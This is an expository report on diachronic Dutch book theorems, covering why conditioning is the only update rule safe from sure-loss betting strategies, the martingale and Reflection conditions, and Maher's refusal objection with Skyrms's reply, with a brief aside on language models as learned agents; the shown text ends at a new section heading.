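# Can an Agent That Revises Its Beliefs Be Exploited by a Sequence of Bets? The Theorems on Conditioning and the Case of Learned Agents

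## Bets, fair prices and rules for updating beliefs

In the theory of subjective probability, a Dutch book is a set of bets that one party finds acceptable when each is offered, but that together lose that party money however events turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working independently in the 1920s and 1930s, used Dutch books to argue that a person's degrees of belief at a single moment ought to obey the laws of probability. Later writers considered an agent that posts prices for bets, learns something, and posts new prices. They asked whether someone could trade against it on both occasions and be certain of a profit. For one precisely described kind of learning, this is impossible if the agent's first prices obey the laws of probability and it revises them by a rule called conditioning, but possible if it uses any other rule.

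The literature uses the word "bookie" for either party to a bet. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, uses it for the party who posts the prices, as at a racetrack. Most authors use it for the clever opponent, as Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*. To avoid confusion, this report uses "agent" for the party whose beliefs are being tested and "bettor" for the party who chooses which bets to make at the agent's prices.

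### Prices at a single moment

A unit bet on A pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's fair price for a bet is the price at which it will either buy or sell the bet. This price equals the bet's expected payoff under the agent's probabilities. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.55 will therefore buy or sell the unit bet for 55 cents.

A price can represent a person's belief because the person must be willing to take either side of the bet at that price. De Finetti made this point in 1931, in a passage translated in Maggis (2023), *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*. The terms on which someone accepts a single bet may reflect a love or fear of risk. But someone who runs a betting bank and must accept any bet in either direction on the same terms cannot set the price in his own favour, because he does not know which side he will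 end up on.

This requires the agent to value money linearly, so that a second dollar is worth as much to it as the first. Hájek's counterexample is a person who needs $1 for the bus home and will gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds to get it. The agent must also accept a package of bets whenever it accepts each bet in the package. This fails for the same traveller if two bets each pay less than the fare but together cover it. Both assumptions limit what betting prices reveal about people, but the theorems stipulate an agent that satisfies them.

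Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and the agent's fair prices for unit bets on them are 0.6 and 0.5.

- The bettor sells the agent both bets, and the agent pays $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10.
- One candidate wins, the agent collects $1.00, and it has lost $0.10 whoever the winner is.

If the prices had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both bets for $0.90 and collected the dollar. Only prices that add up to 1 prevent the bettor from making a guaranteed profit.

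De Finetti's theorem generalises the example. An agent's prices at one time are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices makes a Dutch book. By the theorem, prices are coherent if and only if they are finitely additive probabilities. This means that no price is negative, a bet on something certain costs $1, and a bet on "A or B" costs the sum of the prices of bets on A and on B when A and B cannot both be true.

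One half of the proof gives a Dutch book for each way of breaking these laws. An agent with a negative price for A will pay someone to take a bet on A, which can never lose the holder money. If the agent prices a bet on a certainty below $1, the bettor buys it and collects $1. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the agent's price for "A or B" is higher than its prices for A and B combined. The bettor then sells the agent the bet on "A or B" and buys the bets on A and B separately. The payoffs cancel in every outcome, and the bettor keeps the difference in price. If the price for "A or B" is lower, the bettor reverses every trade.

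Conversely, when the prices are probabilities, every bet bought or sold at its fair price has an expected net payoff of zero, and so does any finite sum of such bets. The bets together therefore cannot lose money in every outcome, because their expected net payoff would then be negative.

Skyrms credits de Finetti with both halves. Hájek credits the second to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955, and complains that authors often leave it out. The argument is incomplete without it, because the first half doesn't rule out that agents that obey the laws of probability are just as exploitable as everyone else. The term "Dutch book" appears in Lehman's paper, *On confirmation and rational betting*, as professional bookmakers' name for a losing book of this kind. The origin of the term seems to be unknown.

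With infinitely many outcomes, an agent can lose in every outcome without being sure to lose at least some fixed positive amount. Suppose a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1 is drawn, and a ticket pays that number in dollars. An agent that gives the ticket away for nothing loses in every outcome, but there is no positive amount that it is sure to lose. De Finetti's definition of a sure loss, in Maggis's modern form, requires a guaranteed loss of at least some fixed positive amount, so this agent counts as coherent. With finitely many outcomes, an agent that loses in every outcome also meets this definition, because it is sure to lose at least the smallest of the possible losses.

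A bet at its fair price gives the agent no expected gain, so it may also be unclear why the agent would trade at all. Skyrms has the bettor pay the agent a small premium on each transaction. As long as the premiums total less than the bettor's guaranteed profit, the agent expects to gain from every trade and the bettor still profits overall.

Philosophers disagree about what a Dutch book proves about an agent's beliefs. Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, plays down the danger of meeting an actual swindler and says the fault is holding two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction. The agent in the election example values a pair of bets at $1.10 when the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. David Christensen, whose objections Hájek reviews, doubts that this shows a defect in the agent's beliefs, because it may show only a defect in the agent's preferences.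 Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, distinguishes the theorems, which can be definitively proved, from the arguments philosophers base on them about how one ought to think. Christensen's doubt does not affect the theorems, which are enough to determine whether a bettor can exploit an agent with given prices.

### Conditional probability and conditional bets

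The conditional probability of A given e, written Pr(A|e), is the probability that A and e are both true divided by the probability of e. Take an agent that gives e a probability of 0.5, gives A a probability of 0.8 conditional on e, and gives A a probability of 0.3 conditional on e being false. (A might be rain on Saturday, and e a falling barometer on Thursday.) Those three numbers fix the price of every bet on A and e:

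| | A true | A false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| e true | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| e false | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The agent's present probability for A is thus 0.55, and Pr(A|e) is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

De Finetti tied this ratio to conditional bets. A conditional bet on A given e pays $1 if both are true and nothing if e is true and A is false. If e is false, the buyer gets the purchase price back. At a price of $0.80, the agent could reproduce this bet with two ordinary bets that cost $0.40 each. One pays $1 if A and e are both true, and the other pays $0.80 if e is false. Together they cost the same as the conditional bet and pay the same in every case.

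An agent that priced the conditional bet at $0.60 while keeping the rest of the table would be open to an immediate Dutch book. The bettor buys the conditional bet for $0.60 and sells the agent two bets: the unit bet on "A and e" for $0.40, and a bet that pays $0.60 if e is false for $0.30. Whatever the bettor receives on the conditional bet equals what the bettor owes the agent on the other two, so the bettor keeps the $0.10 difference between the $0.70 collected and the $0.60 paid.

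### From today's prices to a rule

All three of those trades happen today. Suppose instead that the agent keeps every price in the table, including $0.80 for the conditional bet, then learns that e is true and posts a new price of $0.60 for the unit bet on A. The first day's prices obey the laws of probability, and so do the later ones if the agent now sells the bet against A for $0.40. De Finetti's theorem therefore yields no Dutch book when applied to each day separately. The axioms relate probabilities that a person holds at the same time. They do not require someone who has learned e to condition on it, which means adopting the old Pr(A|e) as the new probability of A, so conditioning needs a separate argument. Ian Hacking drew attention to this gap in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967).

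That argument cannot start from a single change of belief, because a Dutch book must pay the bettor whatever the agent learns. Any agent that learns will change its prices, and a bettor on the right side of the change will make money. If the agent in the example conditions on e, its price for A rises from $0.55 to $0.80, and a bettor who bought early gains 25 cents. If e had been false, the price would have fallen to $0.30 and the same bettor would have lost 25 cents.

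An old and a new price for A don't show whether the agent conditioned, either. A second agent might give A a probability of 0.6 conditional on e and 0.5 otherwise. If it gives e a probability of 0.5, it also starts with a price of 0.55 for A and posts 0.6 after learning e, but it has conditioned correctly. The two agents differ in the other prices they post today.

Skyrms therefore tests today's prices together with the agent's update rule, and calls the pair an epistemic strategy. An update rule is a function, fixed in advance, from each possible observation to the prices that the agent will post after making it. The bettor's strategy is a finite set of trades for today and, for each possible observation, a finite set of trades to make afterwards. The agent is dynamically coherent if no strategy of the bettor's makes a Dutch book against it.

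Skyrms finds it understandable that Hacking, Christensen and others were sceptical of dynamic arguments, and thinks this was because they focused on an agent's earlier and later beliefs without a rule connecting them. Hájek reports that Christensen compares the agent to a married couple. A husband and wife who disagree about the odds are jointly exposed to a Dutch book, but nobody calls either of them irrational for it. Similarly, a person on Monday need not agree with the same person on Thursday. The comparison works well if we consider only the two sets of beliefs. It is weaker against an agent with a fixed rule, because the rule it holds on Monday already determines its Thursday prices for each possible observation. Skyrms concedes that the theorem does not show that anyone must have such a rule.

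An update rule can be learned rather than written down as a formula. A learned agent is a system that acquired its way of turning inputs into predictions or actions through training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, are learned agents. Suppose a user asks such a model how probable A is, then adds a report of e to the input and asks again. If the answer moves from 0.55 to 0.6, the model has updated in context, meaning that its input changed but its parameters did not. Retraining changes the parameters. A developer runs the training procedure again with e among the data, which may also shift the model's answers to unrelated questions. As long as its parameters stay fixed, the model has something like an update rule, since each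 input leads to an answer, or to a spread of answers if the software picks its output partly at random. But nobody chose that rule line by line or published it, so a bettor would have to discover it by questioning the model.

### Lewis's learning situation

The theorem about conditioning is due to David Lewis, who wrote it up in 1972 as a course handout. He assumed that the argument was already well known, but could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973, giving Lewis full credit, and Lewis's own text was not published until 1999.

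Lewis describes a narrow kind of learning. Between today and some later time, the agent will have exactly one of finitely many possible experiences. The propositions that describe these experiences form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Each describes its experience in full detail, so the true one contains everything the agent learns. The agent learns it with certainty and without error. The bettor learns the same proposition and needs to know nothing else. Lewis calls such an agent severely idealised, even superhuman, and much changes when real evidence departs from this ideal.

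Each possible observation must also have a positive probability today, because otherwise the ratio that defines conditional probability would require dividing by zero. This happens when the agent observes the exact value of a continuous quantity, and Rescorla's paper extends the theorem to such cases. Finally, the update rule must be public, because a bettor who can't tell whether the agent's new price will be above or below the old conditional probability won't know which bets to place today.

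In the barometer example, the partition has two members, e and its negation, each with probability 0.5. Conditioning raises the price of A from $0.55 to $0.80 if e is true and lowers it to $0.30 if e is false. Suppose the agent instead announces a faulty rule that gives the same $0.30 if e is false but raises the price only to $0.60 if e is true. At the agent's present prices, a bet on A that stands only if e is true is worth $0.80. Under the announced rule, the agent will sell a bet on A for $0.60 once it learns that e is true. This 20-cent difference arises only if e is true, so the bettor must still choose today's bets so that the agent also loses if e is false.

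## How sequential bets single out conditioning

The bettor can do this with a small side bet on e. Lewis's handout used such a bet to give the argument for conditioning that earlier writers had not supplied. Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditioning, but neither explicitly argued that a bettor could exploit an agent that revises its beliefs in another way, as Skyrms notes in *Coherence*. Hilary Putnam remarked in the early 1960s that such an agent was open to a Dutch book. In 1967, Hacking argued that no betting argument for conditioning was possible. When Teller published Lewis's argument, he credited Lewis with both the idea of an update rule and the proof, according to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*.

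### The bettor's trades

The faulty rule in the example sets the price of A at $0.60 after e, when conditioning would set it at $0.80. Call this gap d, so that d is $0.20 here. In the version that Skyrms gives, the bettor sells the agent three bets today, each at the agent's own fair price:

- a bet that pays $1 if A and e are both true, for $0.40;
- a bet that pays $0.80 if e is false, for $0.40;
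- a bet that pays $0.20 if e is true, for $0.10.

The agent has now paid $0.90. If it learns that e is false, the bettor makes no further trades. If it learns that e is true, the bettor buys a unit bet on A from it at the new price of $0.60. The agent's receipts after today are then as follows:

| | A and e true | e true, A false | e false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on "A and e" | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
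| Bet against e | $0 | $0 | $0.80 |
| Bet on e | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Price for the later sale of the bet on A | $0.60 | $0.60 | no trade |
| Payout on the bet on A that it sold | –$1.00 | $0 | no trade |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The agent gets back $0.80 in every outcome, so it loses $0.10.

The bet on "A and e" and the bet against e together make up a conditional bet on A given e, which costs $0.80 and returns the $0.80 if e is false. In effect, the bettor sells the agent this conditional bet for $0.80 and buys it back for $0.60 if e is true. These trades alone would earn the bettor $0.20 if e is true and nothing if e is false. To profit in both cases, the bettor also sells the agent the side bet, which costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if e is true. The bettor keeps the $0.10 either way, because the gain on the buy-back covers the payout if e is true, and no payout is due if e is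 false.

The same sums work for any numbers. The three bets cost the agent

Pr(A and e) + Pr(A|e) × Pr(not-e) + d × Pr(e).

Because Pr(A and e) equals Pr(A|e) × Pr(e), the agent pays a total of Pr(A|e) + d × Pr(e). If e is false, it gets back Pr(A|e). If e is true, any winnings on "A and e" cancel what it owes on the bet on A that it sold. It keeps the sale price, Pr(A|e) – d, and collects d on the side bet, for a total of Pr(A|e). The agent therefore loses d × Pr(e) in every outcome.

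So a large error after an unlikely observation produces only a small guaranteed loss for each dollar at stake. If the agent had given e a probability of 0.01, the same 20-cent gap would have cost it a fifth of a cent. But because the agent will trade any quantity at its posted prices, the bettor can raise the stakes.

The plan doesn't depend on the agent's price for A after it learns that e is false. The rule in the example agrees with conditioning in that case, but the agent would lose the same 10 cents if it did not. If there were ten possible observations instead of two, a departure from conditioning after any one of them would be enough for the plan to work. The bettor would treat that observation as e, and "e is false" would cover the other nine. The bettor also doesn't need an opinion about whether A or e is true.

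Now suppose that the rule overshoots and sets the price of A at $0.90 after e. Skyrms says only that this case is similar. The bettor reverses the trades that make up the conditional bet, buying it from the agent today for $0.80. If e is true, the bettor then sells the agent a unit bet on A for $0.90 and gains 10 cents. Because the bettor still gains only if e is true, the bettor again sells the agent a side bet on e, which now pays 10 cents if e is true and costs 5 cents.

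The agent takes in $0.80 today and spends $0.05, leaving it with $0.75. If e is false, it owes $0.80 on the bet against e. If e is true, its two bets on A cancel, but it pays $0.90 for the bet on A and collects $0.10 on the side bet. Either way it pays out a net $0.80, so it loses $0.05 overall, which is again d × Pr(e).

The bettor can also afford small premiums that give the agent a reason to trade. In the original example, the bettor could improve each price by 2 cents for the agent. The premiums would total 8 cents if e is true and 6 cents if e is false, because the buy-back happens only if e is true. The agent would still lose 2 cents if e is true and 4 cents if e is false.

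Skyrms thinks the Dutch book is a symptom of an inconsistency that exists even when there is no bettor to exploit it. In his terms in *Coherence*, the agent has committed itself to two betting ratios for the same conditional bet, $0.80 today and $0.60 after e.

The plan assumes that the agent honours its posted prices. Whether an agent that knew the plan could avoid the loss by refusing today's bets is a separate question.

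### An agent that conditions is safe

The construction works against every rule that departs from conditioning, but it doesn't show whether some other plan works against conditioning too. If one did, an agent would gain nothing by conditioning. Skyrms ruled this out in *Dynamic Coherence and Probability Kinematics* (1987) by showing that if the agent conditions, the bettor can get the results of any two-stage plan using only bets made today.

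Suppose the agent conditions, so that its price for A after e is $0.80, and suppose the bettor plans to buy a unit bet on A if e is true. The bettor will gain $0.20 if A and e are both true, lose $0.80 if e is true and A is false, and break even if e is false. The bettor could get the same results with two trades today:

- Buy a bet from the agent, for $0.40, that pays $1 if A and e are both true.
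- Sell the agent a bet, also for $0.40, that pays $0.80 if e is true.

These trades have a net upfront cost of zero. If A and e are both true, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $0.80. If e is true and A is false, the bettor pays out $0.80 and collects nothing. If e is false, no money changes hands.

The bettor can replace any purchase of a unit bet on A after e, at the price Pr(A|e), with two trades today. The bettor buys a bet that pays $1 if A and e are both true and sells a bet that pays Pr(A|e) if e is true. The first costs Pr(A and e) and the second brings in Pr(A|e) × Pr(e), and these amounts are equal by the definition of conditional probability. To replace a later sale, the bettor reverses both trades. Because there are finitely many possible observations and finitely many trades after each, these replacements turn the plan into a finite set of bets at today's fair prices. By de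 Finetti's theorem, no such set of bets loses the agent money in every outcome if today's prices are probabilities. With several rounds of learning, the bettor can replace the last round's trades first and work back to today.

The replacement also shows where a faulty rule goes wrong. Under the rule that sets the price of A at $0.60 after e, a bettor can plan, at no cost today, to buy a unit bet on A for $0.60 if e is true. Getting the same results from trades made today would require buying the bet on "A and e" for $0.40 and selling a bet that pays $0.60 if e is true for $0.30, at a net cost of 10 cents. The agent will therefore pay 10 cents today for something it will give away tomorrow, which suggests a shorter Dutch book. The bettor sells the agent the bet on "A and e" for $0.40 and buys from it, for $0.30, the bet that pays $0.60 if e is true. If e is true, the bettor spends that $0.60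 on a unit bet on A, which covers the bet on "A and e". If e is false, neither side owes anything. The bettor keeps the 10 cents in both cases.

An agent that conditions may still lose heavily. If it gives e a probability of 0.5 and e nearly always turns out to be true, someone who knows this will make money from the agent in the long run. Skyrms's result rules out only plans that make money whatever happens.

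Together, the two results give the theorem from Section 1, that in Lewis's learning situation an agent is dynamically coherent if and only if its prices today are probabilities and its update rule is conditioning. Rescorla describes conditioning as the unique update rule that avoids such Dutch books. In the running example, the agent's only safe prices for A are $0.80 after e and $0.30 after not-e.

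Conditioning is the only coherent rule given today's prices, but the theorem gives no reason to change the rule rather than the prices. The agent could also become coherent by keeping its faulty rule and lowering today's price for the bet on "A and e" from $0.40 to $0.30. Its price for A would then fall to $0.45 and Pr(A|e) to 0.6, so the faulty rule would become conditioning.

Patrick Maher, a critic of dynamic arguments, worried that demanding coherence at any cost could lead people to adopt crazy beliefs. Skyrms responds with the case of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that he can sail on safely. Ulysses could make this change of mind a case of conditioning by becoming certain today that sailing is safe given that he hears the song. Skyrms denies that the theorem tells Ulysses to do this. He also finds it odd to call the result coherence, because Ulysses would first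 have to change his present beliefs, and that change would need its own justification.

### How much depends on the bets on offer

So far the agent has quoted prices for A, e, and "A and e". An agent might quote only some of these, and the fewer bets it offers, the more update rules it can follow without risk of a Dutch book. Below, (0.6, 0.3) means the rule that sets the price of A at $0.60 after e and at $0.30 after not-e. Today's prices are unchanged, with A at $0.55.

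Suppose the agent trades only unit bets on A, today and after the observation, and neither possible result settles whether A is true. Under the rule (0.6, 0.58), the price of a bet on A will rise whatever the agent learns. The bettor buys one today for $0.55 and later sells it back for at least $0.58. If both later prices were below $0.55, the bettor would sell first and buy back later.

Under the rule (0.6, 0.3), the bettor cannot do this, because the price may move either way. If the bettor buys A today and e turns out to be false, the bet is worth only $0.30 at the agent's new price. Further trades at that price have an average payoff of zero by the agent's new probabilities, so the bettor loses on average by those probabilities and must lose in at least one of the cases A and not-A. A bettor who sells A today has the same problem if e is true. When the bettor can trade only A, the agent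 is safe as long as today's price lies between the possible later prices, so the rule that lost the agent 10 cents above is harmless.

Catonini and Lanzani's *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* studies a bettor who likewise cannot bet on the evidence, and explains why this makes the bettor's task harder. In Lewis's setting, the bettor needs a profitable second trade after only one observation, because bets on the evidence guarantee a profit after the others. Without such bets, the bettor must find a trade today that the agent will reverse at a loss to itself after every possible observation.

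An agent that prices several propositions can be exploited even if each price lies between its possible later values. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, gives an example in which the agent prices X at $0.30 and Y at $0.60 today, and tomorrow will price both at $0 or both at $1. Today, the bettor can sell Y to the agent and buy X from it, collecting the $0.30 difference. Since X and Y will have the same price tomorrow, the bettor can then reverse both trades at no net cost.

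To be safe from such trades, today's prices must be a weighted average of the possible later prices, with the same weights for every proposition. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the probabilities that the agent might have after the observation. There must be weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every proposition X

Pr(X) = w₁ × P₁(X) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(X).

Each set of prices can be represented as a point, and the convex hull of tomorrow's possible points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Pettigrew proves that a bettor can guarantee a profit if today's point lies outside this region and cannot if it lies inside.

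In the first half of the proof, he uses the separating hyperplane theorem. If today's point is outside the convex hull, a flat surface separates the two. This surface corresponds to a package of bets that the agent values above an amount m′ today but will value below a smaller amount m tomorrow, whatever it learns. The bettor sells the agent the package for m′ and buys it back for m. Because the second trade is the same after every observation, the bettor doesn't need to know what the agent has learned.

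For the second half, suppose today's prices are the weighted average of the later ones, with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Consider a lottery that picks a possible later state of belief with these weights and then picks an outcome with that state's probabilities. On average over this lottery, neither today's trades nor the later ones lose the agent money, so the trades together cannot lose money in every case.

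This reasoning applies to anything with a price. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, illustrates it with fruit. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader sells an orange for delivery tomorrow, buys two apples with $2 of the proceeds and keeps the remaining dollar. Tomorrow, one apple will sell for at least enough to buy the orange, leaving the trader with the other apple. To prevent such trades, today's prices must be a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible prices, with no negative weights. For bets, though not for fruit, the weights must also add up to 1, because a bet that pays $1 for certain costs $1 on both days.

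#### Adding bets on the evidence

Now suppose the agent also trades bets on e today, but not on "A and e". The rule (0.6, 0.3) is no longer safe. The agent gives each observation a probability of 0.5, so its later prices for A average $0.45, while today's price is $0.55. The bettor sells the agent a unit bet on A for $0.55 today and buys it back after the observation. The agent gains 5 cents on this if e is true and loses 25 cents if e is false. To even out the two results, the bettor also buys from the agent, for $0.15, a bet that pays $0.30 if e is true. The agent then loses 10 cents in both cases.

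If today's price had been lower than the average of the later prices, the bettor would have reversed every trade. The guaranteed loss on each unit bet is the difference between today's price and the average. To avoid it, the agent's probability for A today must equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by today's probabilities for the observations:

Pr(A) = Pr(e) × (price after e) + Pr(not-e) × (price after not-e).

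This is the martingale condition. A martingale is a sequence of quantities in which the expected next value always equals the present one. An agent that meets the condition will still change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction.

The rule (0.6, 0.5) meets the condition, because 0.6 and 0.5 average 0.55. No bettor can make a sure profit against this rule with separate bets on A and on e. The coherent agent from the earlier example, which gives A a probability of 0.6 conditional on e and 0.5 otherwise, would post exactly the same prices for A and for e, today and tomorrow. That agent is safe because it conditions, and a bettor who could trade only A and e could not tell the two agents apart.

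The two agents do charge different prices for the bet on "A and e". The coherent agent charges $0.30, and the agent in the running example charges $0.40. Once the bettor can trade this bet, Lewis's construction costs the second agent $0.10. That agent's price for A is $0.20 too low after e and $0.20 too high after not-e. These errors cancel on average, but the bettor can now exploit each one separately for $0.10, or $0.20 in all.

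Pettigrew derives conditioning from the weighted average above, and credits van Fraassen with having noted the connection. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of e₁, …, eₙ and become certain of it. If it learns e₁, its later probability for e₁ will be 1. If it learns anything else, that probability will be 0. Putting e₁ in place of X therefore leaves only one term of the sum:

Pr(e₁) = w₁.

When the agent trades bets on the evidence, the weights are thus no longer free. They must be today's probabilities of the observations, which gives the martingale condition. Putting "A and e₁" in place of X also leaves one term:

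Pr(A and e₁) = w₁ × P₁(A) = Pr(e₁) × P₁(A).

Dividing by Pr(e₁) shows that P₁(A), the agent's probability for A after learning e₁, must equal Pr(A|e₁). The same steps work for the other observations.

The table gives the loss that a bettor can guarantee under various rules by trading one unit bet on A after the observation.

| Price of A after e and after not-e | Bets on A only | Separate bets on A and e | Bets on A, e and "A and e" |
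|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.30 (conditioning) | none | none | none |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | none | none | $0.20 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 (ignoring the evidence) | none | none | $0.25 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | none | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 0.60 and 0.58 | $0.03 | $0.04 | $0.24 |

#### Agents that cannot describe their evidence

An agent might not offer bets on e because it cannot describe its evidence. Pettigrew considers this case in a blog post, *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*. The agent responds to its evidence in a regular way but has no prices for the propositions that describe it. Pr(A|e) is then undefined, so the agent's rule cannot be compared with it, and Lewis's construction does not apply. Pettigrew asks instead whether one could add prices for the evidence to the agent's existing prices so that its rule would count as conditioning. If not, a bettor can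 exploit the agent.

His proof puts all the agent's prices, today's and those it would post after each possible observation, into one list. For each way the world might be, he makes a copy of the list and replaces some of the prices with the amounts the bets would actually pay. He replaces today's prices and those the agent would post after the observation it would make in that world, and leaves the rest unchanged. If suitable prices for the evidence exist, the original list is a weighted average of the modified ones. Otherwise, it differs from every such average, and its price-by-price differences from the nearest one give the stakes for a Dutch book.

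The rule (0.6, 0.3) passes this test if the agent has no price for e. An agent that gave e a probability of 5/6 would initially price A at 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.55 and reach this rule by conditioning. The agent in the running example can't use this defence, because it has already given e a probability of 0.5.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell introduced the technique known as superconditioning, which represents a change of belief as conditioning in a larger space of propositions. They considered a change to one new probability assignment. *Superconditioning* (2024) extends the technique to a set of possible new assignments, and finds that it works exactly when those assignments satisfy a generalised averaging condition. The added propositions are formal devices that need not correspond to anything the agent has beliefs about, so being able to represent an agent's rule as conditioning is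 weak evidence that the agent reasons by conditioning.

Even an agent that cannot describe its evidence could trade bets on its own later prices. Skyrms considers two such bets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's price for A is $0.60. The other pays $1 if that is the price and A is true. If tomorrow's price is $0.60, the first bet will be worth $1 and the second $0.60. Otherwise, both will be worthless. The second bet will be worth 60% of the first whatever happens, so a bettor can make a sure profit unless today's price for the second is also 60% of today's price for the first.

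The agent's probability for A today, given that its probability tomorrow will be 0.6, must therefore be 0.6, and the same argument works for any other number. Van Fraassen named this principle Reflection in 1984. Averaging over tomorrow's possible probabilities gives the martingale condition again, without assuming anything about what the agent will learn or how it will respond. Over several days, the agent's successive probabilities for A must form a martingale.

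Bets on later prices can replace bets on the evidence only if different observations lead to different prices. An agent that ignores the barometer and keeps its price for A at $0.55 satisfies Reflection, because its probability for A, given that tomorrow's price will be $0.55, is 0.55. A bettor can exploit this agent only with bets that distinguish e from not-e, such as the bet on "A and e" that Lewis used.

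## When the bettor reveals the plan and the agent may refuse

In the running example, the agent buys three bets today, sells one after learning e, and loses 10 cents whatever happens. An agent that knew the bettor's plan could work out this loss before the first trade and decline to buy anything. Isaac Levi raised this objection in *The Demons of Decision* (1987). Maher made the objection precise in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) by drawing the choices as a decision tree, and concluded that Dutch book arguments about changes of belief are fallacious.

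### Declining the first bet

Maher's main target is the argument for Reflection. His example is a driver who gives a 50% chance to having ten drinks tonight. The driver is sure now that driving after ten drinks would be unsafe, but also knows that the drinks would produce complete certainty that it was safe. A bettor plans two bets, with payoffs in units of utility:

- The first is available now. It pays the driver 2 if the driver gets drunk and cannot drive safely, and costs 2 if the driver gets drunk and can. If the driver stays sober, it costs 1.
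- The second is available only if the driver gets drunk. It pays 1 if the driver can drive safely and costs 3 if not.

The first bet is worth ½ × 2 – ½ × 1 = ½ by the driver's present probabilities, so it looks attractive. Once drunk, the driver will feel certain of winning the second. But a driver who takes both bets has a net loss of 1 unit in every case. A sober driver loses 1 on the first bet, and a drunk driver either wins 2 and loses 3 or wins 1 and loses 2.

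The decision tree starts with the choice between accepting and refusing the first bet. If the driver refuses, the tree ends with a payoff of zero. If the driver accepts, chance determines whether the driver gets drunk, and a drunk driver faces a second choice. The driver can predict that choice at the start and see that accepting the first bet leads to a loss of 1 on every path. Refusing is therefore better, and the bettor wins nothing.

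Maher argues that someone can refuse a bet at their own odds without having misstated those odds. For example, a person who thinks rain as likely as not might turn down an even-money bet on rain because the government will tax the winnings and allow no deduction for losses. The driver treats the second offer as a tax of this kind on the first bet.

Maher also considers a driver who is unsure whether the second offer will come. If the driver puts the chance of that offer below one in three, the first bet becomes worth taking. It may then lead to a loss but no longer guarantees one, and Maher sees nothing irrational in risking a loss for a possible gain.

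He regards Lewis's argument for conditioning as essentially the same argument, with the same fault. Armendt (1992), in *Dutch Strategies for Diachronic Rules*, describes the criticism in general terms as the claim that agents can break the rules safely because they know the Dutch book arguments. In Maher's tree for the running example, the agent loses $0.10 if it buys today's three bets and nothing if it refuses them.

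### A bettor who returns after a refusal

Skyrms denies that this objection reveals a mistake in the theorem. The theorem is about an agent that honours its posted prices, and the bettor doesn't have to show that agent a plan. But he thinks the objection suggests a stricter test. In this test, the agent posts only tentative prices today. It trades only with bettors who disclose their complete strategies in advance, and it uses those strategies to decide whether to trade. After the observation, it trades at the prices its update rule gives.

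A complete strategy includes what the bettor will do if the agent refuses. Maher's tree assumes that the bettor leaves, but the plan in the Dutch book was to offer $0.60 for a unit bet on A whenever e turned out to be true. It did not make this offer depend on the earlier trades. Skyrms therefore extends the branch that Maher ended at zero:

1. The agent refuses today's bets. If e is false, the bettor makes no offer and the agent breaks even.
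2. If e is true, the bettor offers $0.60 for a unit bet on A. The agent's probability for A is now 0.6, so it finds the price fair and sells.
3. The agent then loses 40 cents if A is true and gains 60 cents if A is false.
4. Today, the agent gives these results probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 if e is true. It therefore expects to lose 0.8 × $0.40 – 0.2 × $0.60 = $0.20 in that case.
5. Since e has a probability of 0.5, refusing is worth –$0.10 today.

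In general, refusing is worth −d × Pr(e), the same as the guaranteed loss from accepting. The table gives the agent's results, before any premiums, for each combination of choices. The last column uses today's probabilities.

| Today's three bets | Sale of A at $0.60 after e | A and e true | e true, A false | e false | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Sell | –$0.10 | –$0.10 | –$0.10 | –$0.10 |
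| Refuse | Sell | –$0.40 | +$0.60 | $0 | –$0.10 |
| Buy | Refuse | +$0.30 | –$0.70 | –$0.10 | $0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Maher compares the first row with the last. Skyrms points out that an agent cannot decide today never to bet. When the later offer comes, the agent will judge it by its new probabilities and accept. So today it can choose only between the first two rows, which it considers equally good.

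Small premiums break the tie in favor of buying. Suppose the bettor again improves each price by 2 cents. An agent that buys today's bets collects three premiums now and a fourth if e is true, which reduces its expected loss to 3 cents. An agent that refuses them can collect only the fourth, and expects to lose 9 cents. The agent will therefore buy today's bets and accept a certain loss, even though it has seen the whole plan.

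Maher's driver is in the same position if the bettor comes back. Today, the driver is sure that taking the second bet would lose 3 units, and sees a 50% chance of being drunk enough to take it. Refusing the first bet is therefore worth –1.5, which is worse than the certain loss of 1 from accepting it. The bettor doesn't need to offer a premium, because the first bet already favours the driver by half a unit.

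Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, gives a simpler version of the argument. The agent needs to believe only that today's choice will not affect the later offer or its own response, and does not have to predict whether it will accept. Today's bets then improve its position by the amount of the premiums, whatever it does later. In the table, with 2-cent premiums, buying today adds 6 cents to the expected result whether or not the agent later sells.

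### Whether the bettor would make the offer

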